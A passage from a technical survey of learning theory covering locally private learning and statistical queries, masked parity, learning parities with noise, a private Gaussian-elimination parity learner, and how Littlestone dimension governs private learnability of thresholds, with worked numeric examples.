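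The procedure gives the right answer in Warner's survey. Suppose the made-up record is a "no", so R gives yes with probability 1/3 and no with probability 2/3. The true message probabilities are 46.7% and 53.3%, and e^ε is 2. The learner accepts a yes with probability 0.467/0.667 = 0.70 and a no with probability 0.533/1.333 = 0.40. In each round, it therefore outputs yes with probability 0.233 and no with probability 0.267. Given that it outputs something, the probability of yes is 0.233/0.5, or 46.7%, which matches the true probability. A round succeeds with probability e^(−ε), here 1/2, so the learner needs two rounds on average.

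Privacy also makes the estimate of p(w) feasible. If R can produce billions of messages, a typical p(w) is tiny, and an answer with any reasonable tolerance would swamp it. But dividing Pr[R(u) = w] by q(w) gives a ratio that lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε for every record u. The learner therefore requests the average of

(Pr[R(u) = w] − q(w)) / (q(w) · (e^ε − e^(−ε))),

which always lies between −1 and 1, and works out p(w) from the answer. A tolerance of β/(3e^(2ε)t) is enough to keep the simulation of t messages within β of the true protocol, in the sense that no event's probability differs by more than β. The expected number of queries is at most 2e^ε per message.

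If the protocol contacts the same person several times, the later messages must be consistent with the earlier ones. The learner therefore needs the probability of w given that person's previous messages, which is a ratio of two averages. It can estimate both averages in the same way, as long as the privacy parameters of all the randomizers applied to one person add up to at most ε.

These conversions preserve polynomial bounds but not practical sample sizes. For t = 1,000 messages, β = 0.01 and ε = ln 2, the required tolerance is about one in 1.2 million. Answering queries to that precision from a sample would take roughly a trillion examples.

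For the equivalence to also cover running time, the randomizer R must be transparent, meaning that R can be run, and Pr[R(u) = w] computed for any u and w, in polynomial time. Without the second condition, an efficient learner could not evaluate its own queries. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues found that all local protocols in the literature were transparent if close approximations to these probabilities are allowed.

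The SQ equivalence also depends on the condition that each person's privacy parameters add up to at most ε. A weaker condition requires only that the full record of a protocol's messages be ε-private. *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that fully interactive protocols under this weaker condition sometimes need exponentially fewer people than protocols that contact each person once. The SQ equivalence therefore does not limit them, and the paper leaves open whether they could learn parity functions from a sample smaller than exponential in d. Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints*, point out that the known examples of this advantage are rather unnatural problems.

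### Masked parity

Both conversions preserve the number of rounds. If a local protocol sends all its requests before receiving any messages, the matching SQ learner fixes all its queries in advance, and vice versa. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues constructed a class, masked parity, to show that such learners are weaker than those that can choose queries based on earlier answers.

A rule in the class consists of a secret set r of features and a secret bit a. An input consists of d bits x, the index i of a feature, and a switch b. If b = 1, the label shows whether feature i belongs to r. If b = 0, the label is the parity of the number of features in r that are present in x, reversed if a = 1. All inputs are equally likely.

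With d = 128, an adaptive learner needs 129 queries in two rounds. In the first round, it requests, for each feature j, the probability that i = j, b = 1 and the label indicates that j is in r. This probability is 1/256 if j is in r and 0 if not, so the learner can determine r exactly with a tolerance just under 1/512. In the second round, it requests the probability that b = 0 and the label differs from the parity of r. The answer is near 0 if a = 0 and near 1/2 if a = 1.

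A nonadaptive learner must choose its queries about the b = 0 inputs before it knows r. There are 2^128 possible parities, and any fixed query has a noticeable correlation with only a tiny fraction of them. For almost every r, the oracle can therefore answer all the queries without revealing anything about a. Changing a reverses every label with b = 0, so for one value of a, the learner's hypothesis is wrong on at least half of those inputs, and its overall error is at least 1/4. If the rule is chosen at random, a learner that makes a trillion queries with a tolerance of one in seven trillion still has at least a 46% chance of an error this large.

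A nonadaptive learner can easily reach an error of exactly 1/4. It finds r, which determines the label of every input with b = 1, and outputs a randomized hypothesis that guesses uniformly at random on each input with b = 0. Adaptivity is never needed just to beat random guessing under a known distribution, because the learner can compare the labels with a fixed list of nearly uncorrelated rules. Masked parity also separates adaptive from nonadaptive learners only under the uniform distribution. If every input has b = 0, the adaptive learner fails too.

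The resulting relations, for learners with polynomially many examples or queries, polynomially long hypotheses and unlimited computing time, are

noninteractive local = nonadaptive SQ ⊊ interactive local = SQ ⊊ private PAC = PAC.

The first strict inclusion follows from masked parity, so it holds under the uniform distribution. The second follows from ordinary parity functions, which require exponentially many statistical queries to learn, although a trusted party can learn them privately. The second inclusion also holds for distribution-free learning, and it remains strict when learners must be computationally efficient, because the private parity learner is efficient.

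### Learning in a single round

Contacting people repeatedly is slow, and the large systems that used local privacy in the late 2010s mostly worked in one round. So it matters whether ordinary classes, not only specially built ones, require interaction. Conjunctions, for example, do not, because their SQ learner requests one probability per feature and can fix all of these queries in advance.

Without interaction, locally private learning of halfspaces can require exponentially more samples. *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (Daniely and Feldman, 2018) proved this for distribution-free learning, a case that the masked parity result had left open. The proof uses the margin complexity M of a class, which is the smallest 1/γ for which the inputs can be represented as vectors of length 1 so that every rule in the class becomes a halfspace with margin at least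 γ. If a class contains the opposite of each of its rules, any noninteractive learner with error below 1/2 needs a sample of order at least M^(2/3)/e^ε.

For halfspaces over d bits this is 2^(Ω(d)), so the exponent grows at least in proportion to d. For decision lists, which are chains of rules such as "if feature 3 is present, answer 1; otherwise, if feature 8 is absent, answer 0; ...", it is 2^(Ω(d^(1/3))). Interactive local protocols learn both classes from polynomially many examples.

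The proof shows that a noninteractive learner's queries yield a list of m functions, chosen without knowledge of the data. For every true rule and distribution, some function on the list must have a correlation of at least 1/m with the rule. An earlier theorem by Feldman shows that this is possible only if M is at most of order m^(3/2). An adaptive learner avoids the problem by using early answers to decide which functions to try.

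The lower bound still holds for learners that choose queries adaptively, as long as those queries ignore the labels. For this kind of learner, Daniely and Feldman also give an algorithm whose sample size is polynomial in M, 1/α and 1/ε. If the learner knows D, it can answer the label-free queries itself, so the algorithm needs only one round.

When D is unknown, a large margin is not enough for efficient learning in one round. Dagan and Feldman proved that learning halfspaces with margin γ in one round can require a number of people exponential in a power of 1/γ, if the dimension is high enough. This holds for any error up to 1/2 − γ^(1 − r), where r is any constant between 0 and 1, while an error of 1/2 minus a constant times γ is easy to achieve. With interaction, the Perceptron algorithm needs on the order of 1/γ² rounds and a polynomial sample. It was still open when they wrote whether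 a few rounds would be enough.

*The Power of Factorization Mechanisms in Local and Central Differential Privacy* (Edmonds, Nikolov and Ullman, 2019) gives a more precise account of what a single round can achieve. An analyst can answer the queries of interest by asking people other queries and combining the answers. For example, suppose the analyst wants the fraction of temperatures at or below each of T = 2^20 possible values. If everyone adds independent noise to a million answers, the noise has to be very large. The analyst can instead divide the range into halves, quarters and so on for 20 levels, and request the fraction of temperatures in each interval. Each person's temperature lies in only 20 of these intervals, and each fraction the analyst wants is the sum of the fractions in at most 20 intervals.

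To state this in general, let W be a matrix with one row for each query and one column for each possible record. Writing W as a product RA means asking the queries in A and combining the answers according to R. The factorization norm Γ is the smallest possible value of the longest row of R times the longest column of A, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. For the intervals, the row and column lengths are at most √20 each, so Γ² is at most 400. Asking for every fraction directly would give about a million. The analyst may also replace W with a nearby matrix whose entries differ by at most a fixed fraction of α, which can lower Γ further. The number of people who suffice for answering all the queries in a set Q to within α is then of order

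Γ² · log|Q|/(ε²α²).

Edmonds and colleagues prove that no noninteractive protocol can do better by more than logarithmic factors, allowing for a slight change in the accuracy. For thresholds and a fixed accuracy, the upper bound is of order (log T)³ and the lower bound (log T)².

The same lower bound applies to agnostic learning. In one round, the best strategy is essentially to estimate how well each rule in the class agrees with the labels and choose the one that agrees best. Earlier bounds based on the SQ dimension could be off by a factor that is a power of the number of rules, but they also covered protocols with several rounds, which the factorization norm bound does not.

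### Releasing the answers to a whole class

An agnostic learner for a class C needs to find only the rule that best agrees with the labels, while a query release algorithm must approximate the average over the data for every rule in C. Gupta and colleagues showed that, for algorithms that use statistical queries, the two tasks take nearly the same number of queries. If an agnostic learner for C makes k queries, some release algorithm makes on the order of kd/α². Conversely, a release algorithm that makes k queries gives an agnostic learner that makes at most 2k.

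The second direction is easier. The learner runs the release algorithm once for the examples labelled 1 and once for those labelled 0. The two answers for each rule show how often that rule agrees with the labels, so the learner can choose the best rule without further queries.

For the other direction, the release algorithm keeps a guess at the distribution of the data, starting with the uniform distribution over all 2^d records. To find where the guess is wrong, it imagines a mixture in which half the examples come from the data, with label 1, and half come from the guess, with label 0. If a rule c has average P on the data and P′ on the guess, it agrees with these labels with probability

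1/2 + (P − P′)/2.

An agnostic learner therefore finds the rule whose average the guess underestimates most, and the same method with the labels swapped finds the largest overestimate. The algorithm then adjusts the guess to reduce that error. Each adjustment lowers the relative entropy between the data and the guess, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The decrease is of order α² each time. Since the relative entropy starts at d ln 2 at most and cannot fall below 0, on the order of d/α² adjustments are enough for the guess to give good answers for the whole class.

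This limits private algorithms even when a trusted party holds the data. Since no efficient SQ learner can learn conjunctions agnostically when α shrinks as d grows, no efficient SQ algorithm can release the averages of all conjunctions to that accuracy. According to Gupta and colleagues, almost every private algorithm known at the time could run on statistical queries, and the main exception was the private parity learner. The limit applies to the running time of any such SQ algorithm, even if its privacy proof doesn't involve the local model. For a fixed α, Gupta and colleagues gave a polynomial-time private algorithm that answers all but a small fraction of the conjunctions accurately.

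The best known bound for answering every conjunction has since improved. *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (2025) gives an SQ learner whose query count, running time and 1/τ are all about 2^(d^(1/3)) for fixed α, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) states the same bound for conjunctions. By the equivalences above, this gives an interactive local protocol that releases all conjunctions using about 2^(d^(1/3)) people, again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A one-round protocol needs at least 2^(Ω(√d)) people, by the lower bound of Edmonds and colleagues.

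## Parity functions, learnable privately but hard to learn with noise

Parity functions show that learning privately and learning with random label noise are different requirements. A trusted party can learn them efficiently and privately, but nobody knows how to learn them efficiently once random noise flips some of the labels. An efficient statistical query (SQ) learner can handle such noise and can also be made private, but parity functions have no efficient SQ learner.

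### Solving for the secret set

A parity function has a secret set r of the d features. An input gets label 1 if it has an odd number of the features in r, and 0 otherwise. We can write r as bits r₁, ..., r_d, where r_j = 1 if feature j belongs to the set. The label of x is then the sum of r_j over the features present in x, modulo 2 (so that 1 + 1 = 0). Each clean example is therefore a linear equation. Suppose d = 4 and the learner sees these four examples:

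| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | r₁ + r₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | r₂ + r₃ = 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | r₃ + r₄ = 0 |
| 1011 | 1 | r₁ + r₃ + r₄ = 1 |

Adding the last two equations cancels r₃ and r₄ and leaves r₁ = 1. The first equation then gives r₂ = 0, the second r₃ = 1 and the third r₄ = 1, so the secret set consists of features 1, 3 and 4.

Gaussian elimination does the same for any d in polynomial time, as the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains. If the equations have several solutions, any of them works. There are as many parities as monotone conjunctions, so 1,479 examples are again enough for d = 100, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01.

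If the third label is flipped to 1, the same steps give r₁ = 0, r₂ = 1, r₃ = 0 and r₄ = 1, a parity that disagrees with the true one on half of all inputs. The learner cannot detect the mistake from these four equations alone. A fifth example, 1000 with label 1, contradicts them, because its input is the sum of the third and fourth inputs but its label is not the sum of their labels. Even then, the learner cannot tell which of those three labels is false.

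### Why averages reveal nothing

With labels −1 and 1, the product of two different parities is the parity of the features that belong to exactly one of the two sets. Flipping one of those features changes the product's sign, so on uniformly random bits the product is 1 half the time and −1 half the time. Any two different parities therefore have correlation 0, and the SQ dimension is 2^d, the size of the whole class. A learner that requests the label's correlation with one parity after another gets 0 until it tries the right set.

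The lower bound for statistical queries therefore implies that a learner needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance, and answering queries to within that tolerance would take exponentially many examples.

Other SQ lower bounds build on this one. For example, Reyzin shows that a decision tree with d − 1 nodes can compute the parity of log₂ d features, so small decision trees also have an SQ dimension that grows faster than any polynomial. But no polynomial-time algorithm is known for learning those trees, even from clean data, whereas Gaussian elimination can learn parities from clean data.

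### Learning parity with noise

In learning parity with noise, the inputs are d uniformly random bits and each label flips with probability η. The true parity disagrees with a fraction η of the labels and every other parity with half of them, so for d = 100 and η = 0.1, about 920 examples are enough to identify the true one with probability 99%. But a brute-force search has to compare 2^100 parities. Kalai, Mansour and Verbin (2008), in *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning*, attribute the difficulty to computation, not to a shortage of data.

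One alternative is to run Gaussian elimination on many small batches until one has no false labels, the method Kearns and Li used against malicious noise. With η = 0.1, the probability that a batch of d examples has no false labels is about 1 in 38,000 for d = 100, which is manageable, but about 1 in 10^46 for d = 1,000.

Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for learning parities with noise. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) makes the usual assumption that no such algorithm can recover a random secret set with constant probability. A random secret is as hard to recover as any other, because a learner can turn any secret into a random one by adding the parity of a random set to every label.

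The evidence for this belief is indirect. The problem amounts to decoding a random linear code, an old problem in coding theory, and cryptographers have based several schemes on its difficulty. Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) proved in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* that an efficient algorithm would also settle an open question by making DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions, efficiently learnable under the uniform distribution. This would follow even if the algorithm were efficient only for parities of a logarithmic number of features. But nobody has shown that noisy parity is NP-hard. Kalai, Mansour and Verbin compare it to factoring, which seems easier than the NP-hard problems but has no known efficient algorithm.

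### Adding examples in blocks

*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000; journal version 2003) gives an algorithm that runs in time 2^(O(d/log d)) for any constant η below 1/2. Like Gaussian elimination, the algorithm adds examples, but it keeps the number in each sum small.

The number matters because errors accumulate. The sum of s noisy labels is the correct label for the sum of the s inputs with probability

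½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s.

With η = 0.1, the sum of two labels is correct with probability 82%, and the sum of sixteen with probability 51.4%. For a hundred labels, the probability exceeds one half by about one in ten billion. Gaussian elimination can sum as many as d examples, so when d is large its answers are little better than random guesses.

Suppose d = 100 and each input is divided into five blocks of 20 bits. The learner draws 5 · 2^20 examples, about five million, and groups those that agree on the last block. In each group it picks one example, adds it to all the others and discards it, which leaves the last block of every remaining input zero. There are at most 2^20 groups, so this step discards at most about a million examples. After the learner repeats the step for the fourth, third and second blocks, at least a million inputs remain that are zero outside the first block, and each is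 a sum of 16 original inputs.

With probability about 63%, one of these inputs is 1 followed by 99 zeros, whose correct label is r₁. The learner chooses which examples to add by looking only at their inputs, so the errors in their labels remain independent, and the sum of the 16 noisy labels equals r₁ with probability 51.4%. The learner repeats the procedure on fresh data and takes the majority value of about 23,000 such sums, which differs from r₁ with probability less than 1 in 10,000. It finds the other bits the same way after rotating the features.

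In general, the algorithm uses about ½ log₂ d blocks of 2d/log₂ d bits each. Each sum contains fewer than √d labels, and the number of votes is at most 2^(O(√d)). The running time and the number of examples needed depend mainly on the number of possible groups, 2^(2d/log₂ d). For d = 100 and η = 0.1, waiting for a clean batch is faster. At constant η, the block method is faster for large d, because d/log d grows more slowly than d.

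Kearns had proved that efficient SQ learning implies efficient learning with random noise, and this modest speedup was enough to show that the converse fails. When the secret set lies within the first k = log d · log log d features (up to a constant factor), the algorithm takes time 2^(O(k/log k)), which is polynomial in d. But there are 2^k such parities, or d^(log log d), all uncorrelated, so no efficient SQ learner exists for them.

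The gap is narrow, as Blum and colleagues acknowledge. For d = 65,536 and base-2 logarithms, k is 64 and the number of parities is only d⁴. The result also assumes a constant noise rate. Many definitions require a running time polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η) as well, which the algorithm does not achieve as η approaches 1/2.

Blum and colleagues also asked whether queries about several examples at once are more powerful than queries about one. Queries about d examples are enough to learn parity. For instance, a learner can find r₁ by requesting the probability that d random examples have linearly independent inputs and that Gaussian elimination on them gives r₁ = 1. But if a learner only has to do slightly better than guessing, any class it can learn under a given distribution with queries about O(log d) examples is one it can also learn with ordinary queries.

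*Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (April 2026) still gives the best known running time for the standard problem as 2^(Θ(d/log d)) when η is at least of order 1/log d, and e^(Θ(ηd)) when it is lower. The second expression matches the time needed to wait for a batch of noiseless examples. Researchers conjecture that the problem remains hard even at a noise rate of order log²d/d. The paper's own faster algorithm is for sparse equations. If each equation involves only five unknowns and η = d^(−0.7), it takes time e^(d^0.1), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

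### A private learner that often gives no answer

The exponential mechanism can learn parities privately from few examples, but it has to weigh all 2^d of them. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues found a polynomial-time alternative based on Gaussian elimination. For ε up to 1/2, it works as follows:

1. With probability 1/2, output "no answer" and stop.
2. Select each example independently with probability ε/4.
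3. Solve the linear equations given by the selected examples.
4. Output a solution chosen uniformly at random, or "no answer" if there is none.

The random choice in step 4 limits how much one record can raise the probability of any solution. In the four-feature example, the first three equations have two solutions, 1011 and 0100, and the learner picks each with probability 1/2. The fourth equation rules out 0100, so the probability of 1011 doubles to 1. Adding an equation consistent with the others either leaves the set of solutions unchanged or halves it, so no solution's probability can more than double. If the learner instead returned the first solution in alphabetical order, one record could change the output completely.

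Random choice alone is not private, because the fourth equation also lowers the probability of 0100 from 1/2 to 0. Step 2 fixes this by usually leaving the record out. With ε = 0.5, the learner selects the record with probability 1/8. Suppose the learner has selected the other three records. If the fourth label is 1, the learner picks 1011 with probability 7/8 · 1/2 + 1/8 = 56.25%. If the label is 0, selecting the fourth record rules out 1011 instead, so the probability is 7/8 · 1/2 = 43.75%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.29, which is below the limit of e^0.5, or 1.65.

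If a data set is consistent, steps 2 to 4 always produce a solution, so without step 1, the output "no answer" would prove that the data contained a contradiction. Replacing one record with a false one can make the equations inconsistent, which could raise the probability of "no answer" from 0 to as much as 12.5%. With step 1, the same change raises the probability from 50% to at most 56.25%.

One run gives a parity with error at most α with probability at least 1/4, provided that

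n ≥ (8/(εα)) · (d ln 2 + ln 4).

For d = 100, ε = 0.5 and α = 0.05, that is about 22,600 examples. To make failure unlikely, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues run the learner on separate batches, add Laplace noise to each hypothesis's error rate on a test set, and keep the hypothesis with the lowest noisy error rate. This takes on the order of d · log(1/β)/(εα) examples. With β = 0.01, the constants in the proof bring the total to more than two million examples, but the running time is polynomial.

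The learner's accuracy guarantee assumes correct labels. In a single run on 22,600 examples, it selects about 2,800. If 10% of the labels are false, about 280 of the selected examples give wrong equations, and the learner almost certainly gives no answer. Changing one record still barely affects its output probabilities, but this doesn't help it find the right parity. How many corrupted records a private learner can tolerate has to be analyzed separately.

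Parities can also be learned efficiently under another stability requirement, replicability. A replicable learner, run on two independent samples with the same internal random bits, must usually output the same hypothesis both times. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives such a learner for parities. It also ends by choosing a random solution to a linear system, and it runs in time of order n²d³ on n examples.

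### Parity with arbitrary labels

Agnostic learning of parities is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, because random noise at rate η is the special case in which opt = η. Suppose η = 0.1 and an agnostic learner returns a hypothesis that disagrees with at most 14% of the noisy labels. A hypothesis with error e against the true parity disagrees with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)e of the noisy labels, so e is at most 0.04/0.8, or 5%.

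Feldman and colleagues showed that the converse also holds if the inputs are uniformly random bits. If an adversary flips 10% of the labels, the true parity still has a correlation of 0.8 with them, but the adversary can choose the flips so that many other parities also correlate slightly with the labels. Random noise never creates these extra correlations, so an algorithm designed for random noise might fail. The reduction removes them in three steps.

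First, the learner replaces pairs of examples with their sums. This squares every correlation, so the true parity's correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The squares of the original correlations add up to at most 1, so the new correlations themselves add up to at most 1.

Next, the learner removes any overall imbalance between the two labels. Half the time it keeps an example unchanged, and otherwise it pairs the input with the opposite of a label from another, independent example. This halves the remaining correlations, so the true parity's correlation is now 0.32.

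Finally, the learner draws m random sets of features. For each example, it picks some of these sets at random and flips the features in each one, without changing the label. A parity is unaffected if its secret set shares an even number of features with every random set. Any other parity has its value reversed half the time, so its correlation with the label drops to 0. The true parity keeps its correlation with probability 2^(−m), and when it does, few others are likely to. This step would never remove the overall imbalance, so the learner has to do that first.

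When the true parity survives nearly alone, the data look almost exactly like a parity with random noise at rate (1 − 0.32)/2 = 0.34, or in general

1/4 + η − η².

The learner runs a noisy-parity algorithm, tests the answer on the original data and repeats with new random sets until it finds the true parity. Its running time is polynomial in the running time and sample size of the noisy-parity algorithm. With the block method, the learner takes time 2^(O(d/log d)) for any constant η below 1/2. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (September 2026) still cites this combination for parities with adversarial label noise.

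Kalai, Mansour and Verbin reached the same running time for every distribution of inputs. They adapted the block method to do slightly better than guessing whenever some parity does, then used a form of boosting to bring the error close to opt. The resulting hypothesis is not a parity. A theorem of Håstad implies that the problem is intractable for arbitrary distributions if the learner must output a parity. A learner that can choose inputs and request their labels can use a method of Goldreich and Levin to solve the uniform-distribution problem in polynomial time, even with adversarial label noise.

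The table summarizes what is known about learning parities over all d features.

| Model | Efficient learner | Best known bound | Proved or conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean PAC | Yes | Order of (d + log(1/β))/α examples | Proved |
| Random noise, constant η | None known | Time 2^(O(d/log d)) | Algorithm proved; hardness conjectured |
| Statistical queries | No | At least (2^d · τ² − 1)/2 queries | Proved |
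| Local privacy | No | Number of people exponential in d | Proved if each person's privacy parameters add up to at most ε |
| Central privacy, with a trusted party | Yes | Order of d · log(1/β)/(εα) examples | Proved |
| Agnostic, any hypothesis | None known | Time 2^(O(d/log d)) | Algorithm proved; hardness follows from the noisy-parity conjecture |
| Agnostic, hypothesis must be a parity | No, if P ≠ NP | NP-hard for arbitrary distributions | Proved |

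## Classes that tolerate noise but cannot be learned privately

Thresholds on an infinite line have VC dimension 1, so empirical risk minimization learns them under malicious noise, and sorting the sample makes the search fast. But no differentially private algorithm can learn them for every distribution, however many examples it has and however long it runs. Therefore, no method can turn every noise-tolerant learner into a private one. Parity functions, in contrast, are easy to learn privately but apparently hard to learn from noisy labels.

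The exponential mechanism learns any finite class privately, but it needs a sample that grows with ln|C|. If a sensor records temperatures to 20 binary digits, there are about 2^20 thresholds, and every further digit doubles that number. With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.05, each digit adds about 28 examples to the bound ln|C|/(εα), ignoring constants. On an infinite line the bound is infinite. The statistical query learner that halves the range also needs two more queries for each digit. This is consistent with the earlier result that privacy preserves learnability from polynomially many examples, because that result concerned inputs of d bits, for which ln|C| is only about 0.69d in the case of thresholds.

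The exponential mechanism might use more samples than necessary to learn thresholds privately. Researchers ruled out every other private algorithm using the Littlestone dimension, a measure of a class's richness from online learning.

### Mistakes that an adversary can force

In online learning, the learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts each label, and then sees the correct one. An adversary chooses the inputs and labels, with the only constraint that some rule in the class must fit all of them. The Littlestone dimension L of the class is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best deterministic learner.

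A mistake tree describes the adversary's strategy. It is a complete binary tree in which every internal node has an input and a branch below it for each label, 0 and 1. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some rule in the class gives the inputs on that path the labels of the branches taken. The adversary starts at the root and always takes the branch that contradicts the learner's prediction, so a shattered tree of depth L forces L mistakes.

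One example is the class of thresholds on the points 1 to 8, where the rule with threshold t labels x as 1 if x ≥ t. The root of the tree is 4, where label 1 leads to 2 and label 0 leads to 6. In the same way, 2 leads to 1 or 3, and 6 leads to 5 or 7. Each of the eight paths matches one threshold from 1 to 8, so L is at least 3. For instance, only threshold 6 labels 4 as 0, 6 as 1 and 5 as 0. A tree of depth 4 has 16 paths, which need 16 different rules, but the class has only nine (the eight thresholds and the rule that labels every point 0). L is therefore exactly 3.

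The same tree is a binary search, with depth ⌊log₂(N + 1)⌋ on N points. On an infinite line the adversary can keep choosing midpoints forever, so L is infinite although v is 1. The two dimensions differ because shattering a set requires every labelling of the same inputs, whereas the next input in a mistake tree can depend on the earlier labels. L is at least v, and *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) notes that it is at most log₂|C|.

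Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves the optimal number of mistakes. For each input, it groups the rules that fit the data so far by the label they give it, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. Every mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining class by at least one.

### Pure privacy

Under pure privacy, where δ = 0, a different quantity determines the sample size: the representation dimension, which Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer introduced in 2013. A random finite list of hypotheses, drawn without looking at any data, represents the class if, for every rule in the class and every distribution, the list has probability at least 3/4 of containing a hypothesis with error at most 1/4. The representation dimension is the logarithm of the length of the shortest such list.

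Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, recount that the representation dimension gives the optimal sample size up to constant factors, for fixed α, β and ε. For the upper bound, the exponential mechanism can choose a hypothesis from the list using a sample proportional to the logarithm of the list's length. For the lower bound, suppose a purely private learner succeeds with probability 3/4 on n examples. Replacing all n examples with made-up records changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^(εn), so each run on the made-up records still produces a good hypothesis with probability at least ¾e^(−εn). About 2e^(εn) runs therefore give a valid list, and the representation dimension is at most about εn.

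For thresholds on N points, a purely private learner needs on the order of log N examples, so the exponential mechanism is already optimal there. But a purely private learner can also fail on classes with a tiny Littlestone dimension. One example is the class of lines on a p × p grid, with arithmetic modulo a prime p, where each rule assigns label 1 to the points of one line y = ax + b and 0 to all others. Two points determine the line, so an online learner that predicts 0 unless earlier examples imply a 1 makes at most two mistakes, but the representation dimension is of order log p.

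Privately learning lines takes far fewer samples when δ is positive. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) gives a sample size under approximate privacy on the order of min{log p, log(1/δ)}/(αε) for constant β. With p near 10^30 and δ = 10^(−6), log(1/δ) is about a fifth of log p, so increasing p further does not change the minimum.

### Why thresholds defeat every private learner

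Approximate privacy also reduces the number of examples needed to learn thresholds, but only to roughly the iterated logarithm log* N, the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm to bring N down to 1 or less. It is 4 for N = 65,536 and 5 for every larger N up to 2^65,536. The best known private learner needs a number of examples close to this order. In 2015, Bun, Nissim, Stemmer and Vadhan proved a lower bound of order log* N for learners that must output a threshold. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) extended the bound to learners that may output any hypothesis. Since log* N grows without limit, no finite sample is enough to learn thresholds on an infinite line with approximate privacy.

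An arbitrary learner could treat every temperature differently, which makes the proof difficult. Alon and colleagues dealt with this using Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees a regular pattern inside any large enough structure. From any set of n + 1 temperatures, they leave one out, label the lower half of the others 0 and the upper half 1, and train the learner on them. They then record the probability that its hypothesis labels the missing temperature 1, rounded to a multiple of 1/(100n). Leaving out each temperature in turn gives a list of n + 1 numbers, which serves as the colour of the set. By Ramsey's theorem, a large enough domain contains a large subset in which all sets of n + 1 temperatures have the same colour. Within that subset, the learner's prediction depends almost entirely on how many training examples lie below a temperature, not on the temperature itself.

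Four training examples (n = 4) divide the line into five gaps, in which the learner might give label 1 with probability 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, from left to right. An accurate learner must go from low probabilities to high ones, so the probability must jump by at least order 1/n between some two neighbouring gaps. Here it jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 at the second example. If that example moves along the line while the others stay fixed, temperatures just below it still get label 1 with probability 0.1, and those just above it with probability 0.5, so the learner's output reveals the position of a single record.

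One output reveals this only faintly, but we can imagine running the learner D times on the same data and averaging the predictions. With D of order n², up to logarithmic factors, a binary search on the averages finds the record's position with probability at least 2/3. The D runs together are also private, with parameters Dε and Dδ. For ε = 0.1, the search must therefore return any given position with probability at least ½e^(−0.1D), wherever the record is. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so there are at most 2e^(0.1D) positions.

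This limits the regular subset to about 2^(n²) temperatures, again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. But Ramsey's theorem guarantees a larger subset once N exceeds a tower of exponentials of height about n. A private learner on N points therefore needs n to be at least of order log* N.

The averaging step requires δ to be at most of order 1/(n² log n), which is about one in seven million for n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Dharangutte and Sanyal compare the prediction probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated runs, and their proof needs only δ ≤ c/n for a constant c.

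A theorem that Shelah proved in model theory in 1978 extends the bound from thresholds to all classes. A class of Littlestone dimension L contains at least ⌊log₂ L⌋ thresholds, meaning inputs x₁, x₂, ... and rules h₁, h₂, ... for which h_i(x_j) = 1 exactly when i ≤ j. So every private learner for the class needs at least order log* L examples, and a class with infinite L has no private learner. Halfspaces over the real numbers have no private learner because they contain thresholds along any line, but halfspaces with a margin can be learned privately.

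The impossibility result rules out a guarantee that holds at every precision, but it matters less for data that a computer can store. If temperatures are recorded with 64 binary digits, then N = 2^64 and log* N = 5, so the lower bound for thresholds is a small constant.

### From few mistakes to privacy

Alon and colleagues left open whether all classes with finite L can be learned privately. Bun, Livni and Moran (2020), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, proved that they all can. A class is therefore learnable with approximate privacy exactly when it is learnable online.

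Their proof uses global stability. A learner is globally stable if, for every distribution and true rule, there is one hypothesis that it outputs with at least some fixed probability p when given a fresh random sample. Unlike differential privacy, which constrains the effect of changing one record, global stability constrains what happens when all the records change.

To build such a learner, Bun and colleagues feed random examples to the Standard Optimal Algorithm. Once the algorithm has made L mistakes on correctly labelled data, it must have found the true rule, since otherwise an adversary could force another mistake. Random examples may cause fewer mistakes, so a tournament forces the rest:

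1. Run the algorithm on two independent samples. If the two hypotheses often coincide, some hypothesis is already a frequent output.
2. Otherwise, choose an input on which the hypotheses disagree and guess its label with a coin toss.
3. Add this example to the sample whose hypothesis contradicts the guess, which forces a mistake.
4. Let the winners of such contests meet in further rounds, up to L in all.

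The true rule emerges if the guesses are right in both branches leading to every contest. The probability of this after k rounds, p_k, is about ½ · p_(k−1)², starting from p₀ = 1. For L = 3 this gives 1/128. For L = 10 it gives about 1 in 10^308, which is why the method needs such an enormous sample.

A hypothesis that the learner outputs often also has low error. The learner's output always fits all n fresh examples at the end of its sample, and a fixed hypothesis with error a fits them with probability (1 − a)^n. If the learner outputs that hypothesis with probability p, then p is at most (1 − a)^n, so a is at most ln(1/p)/n.

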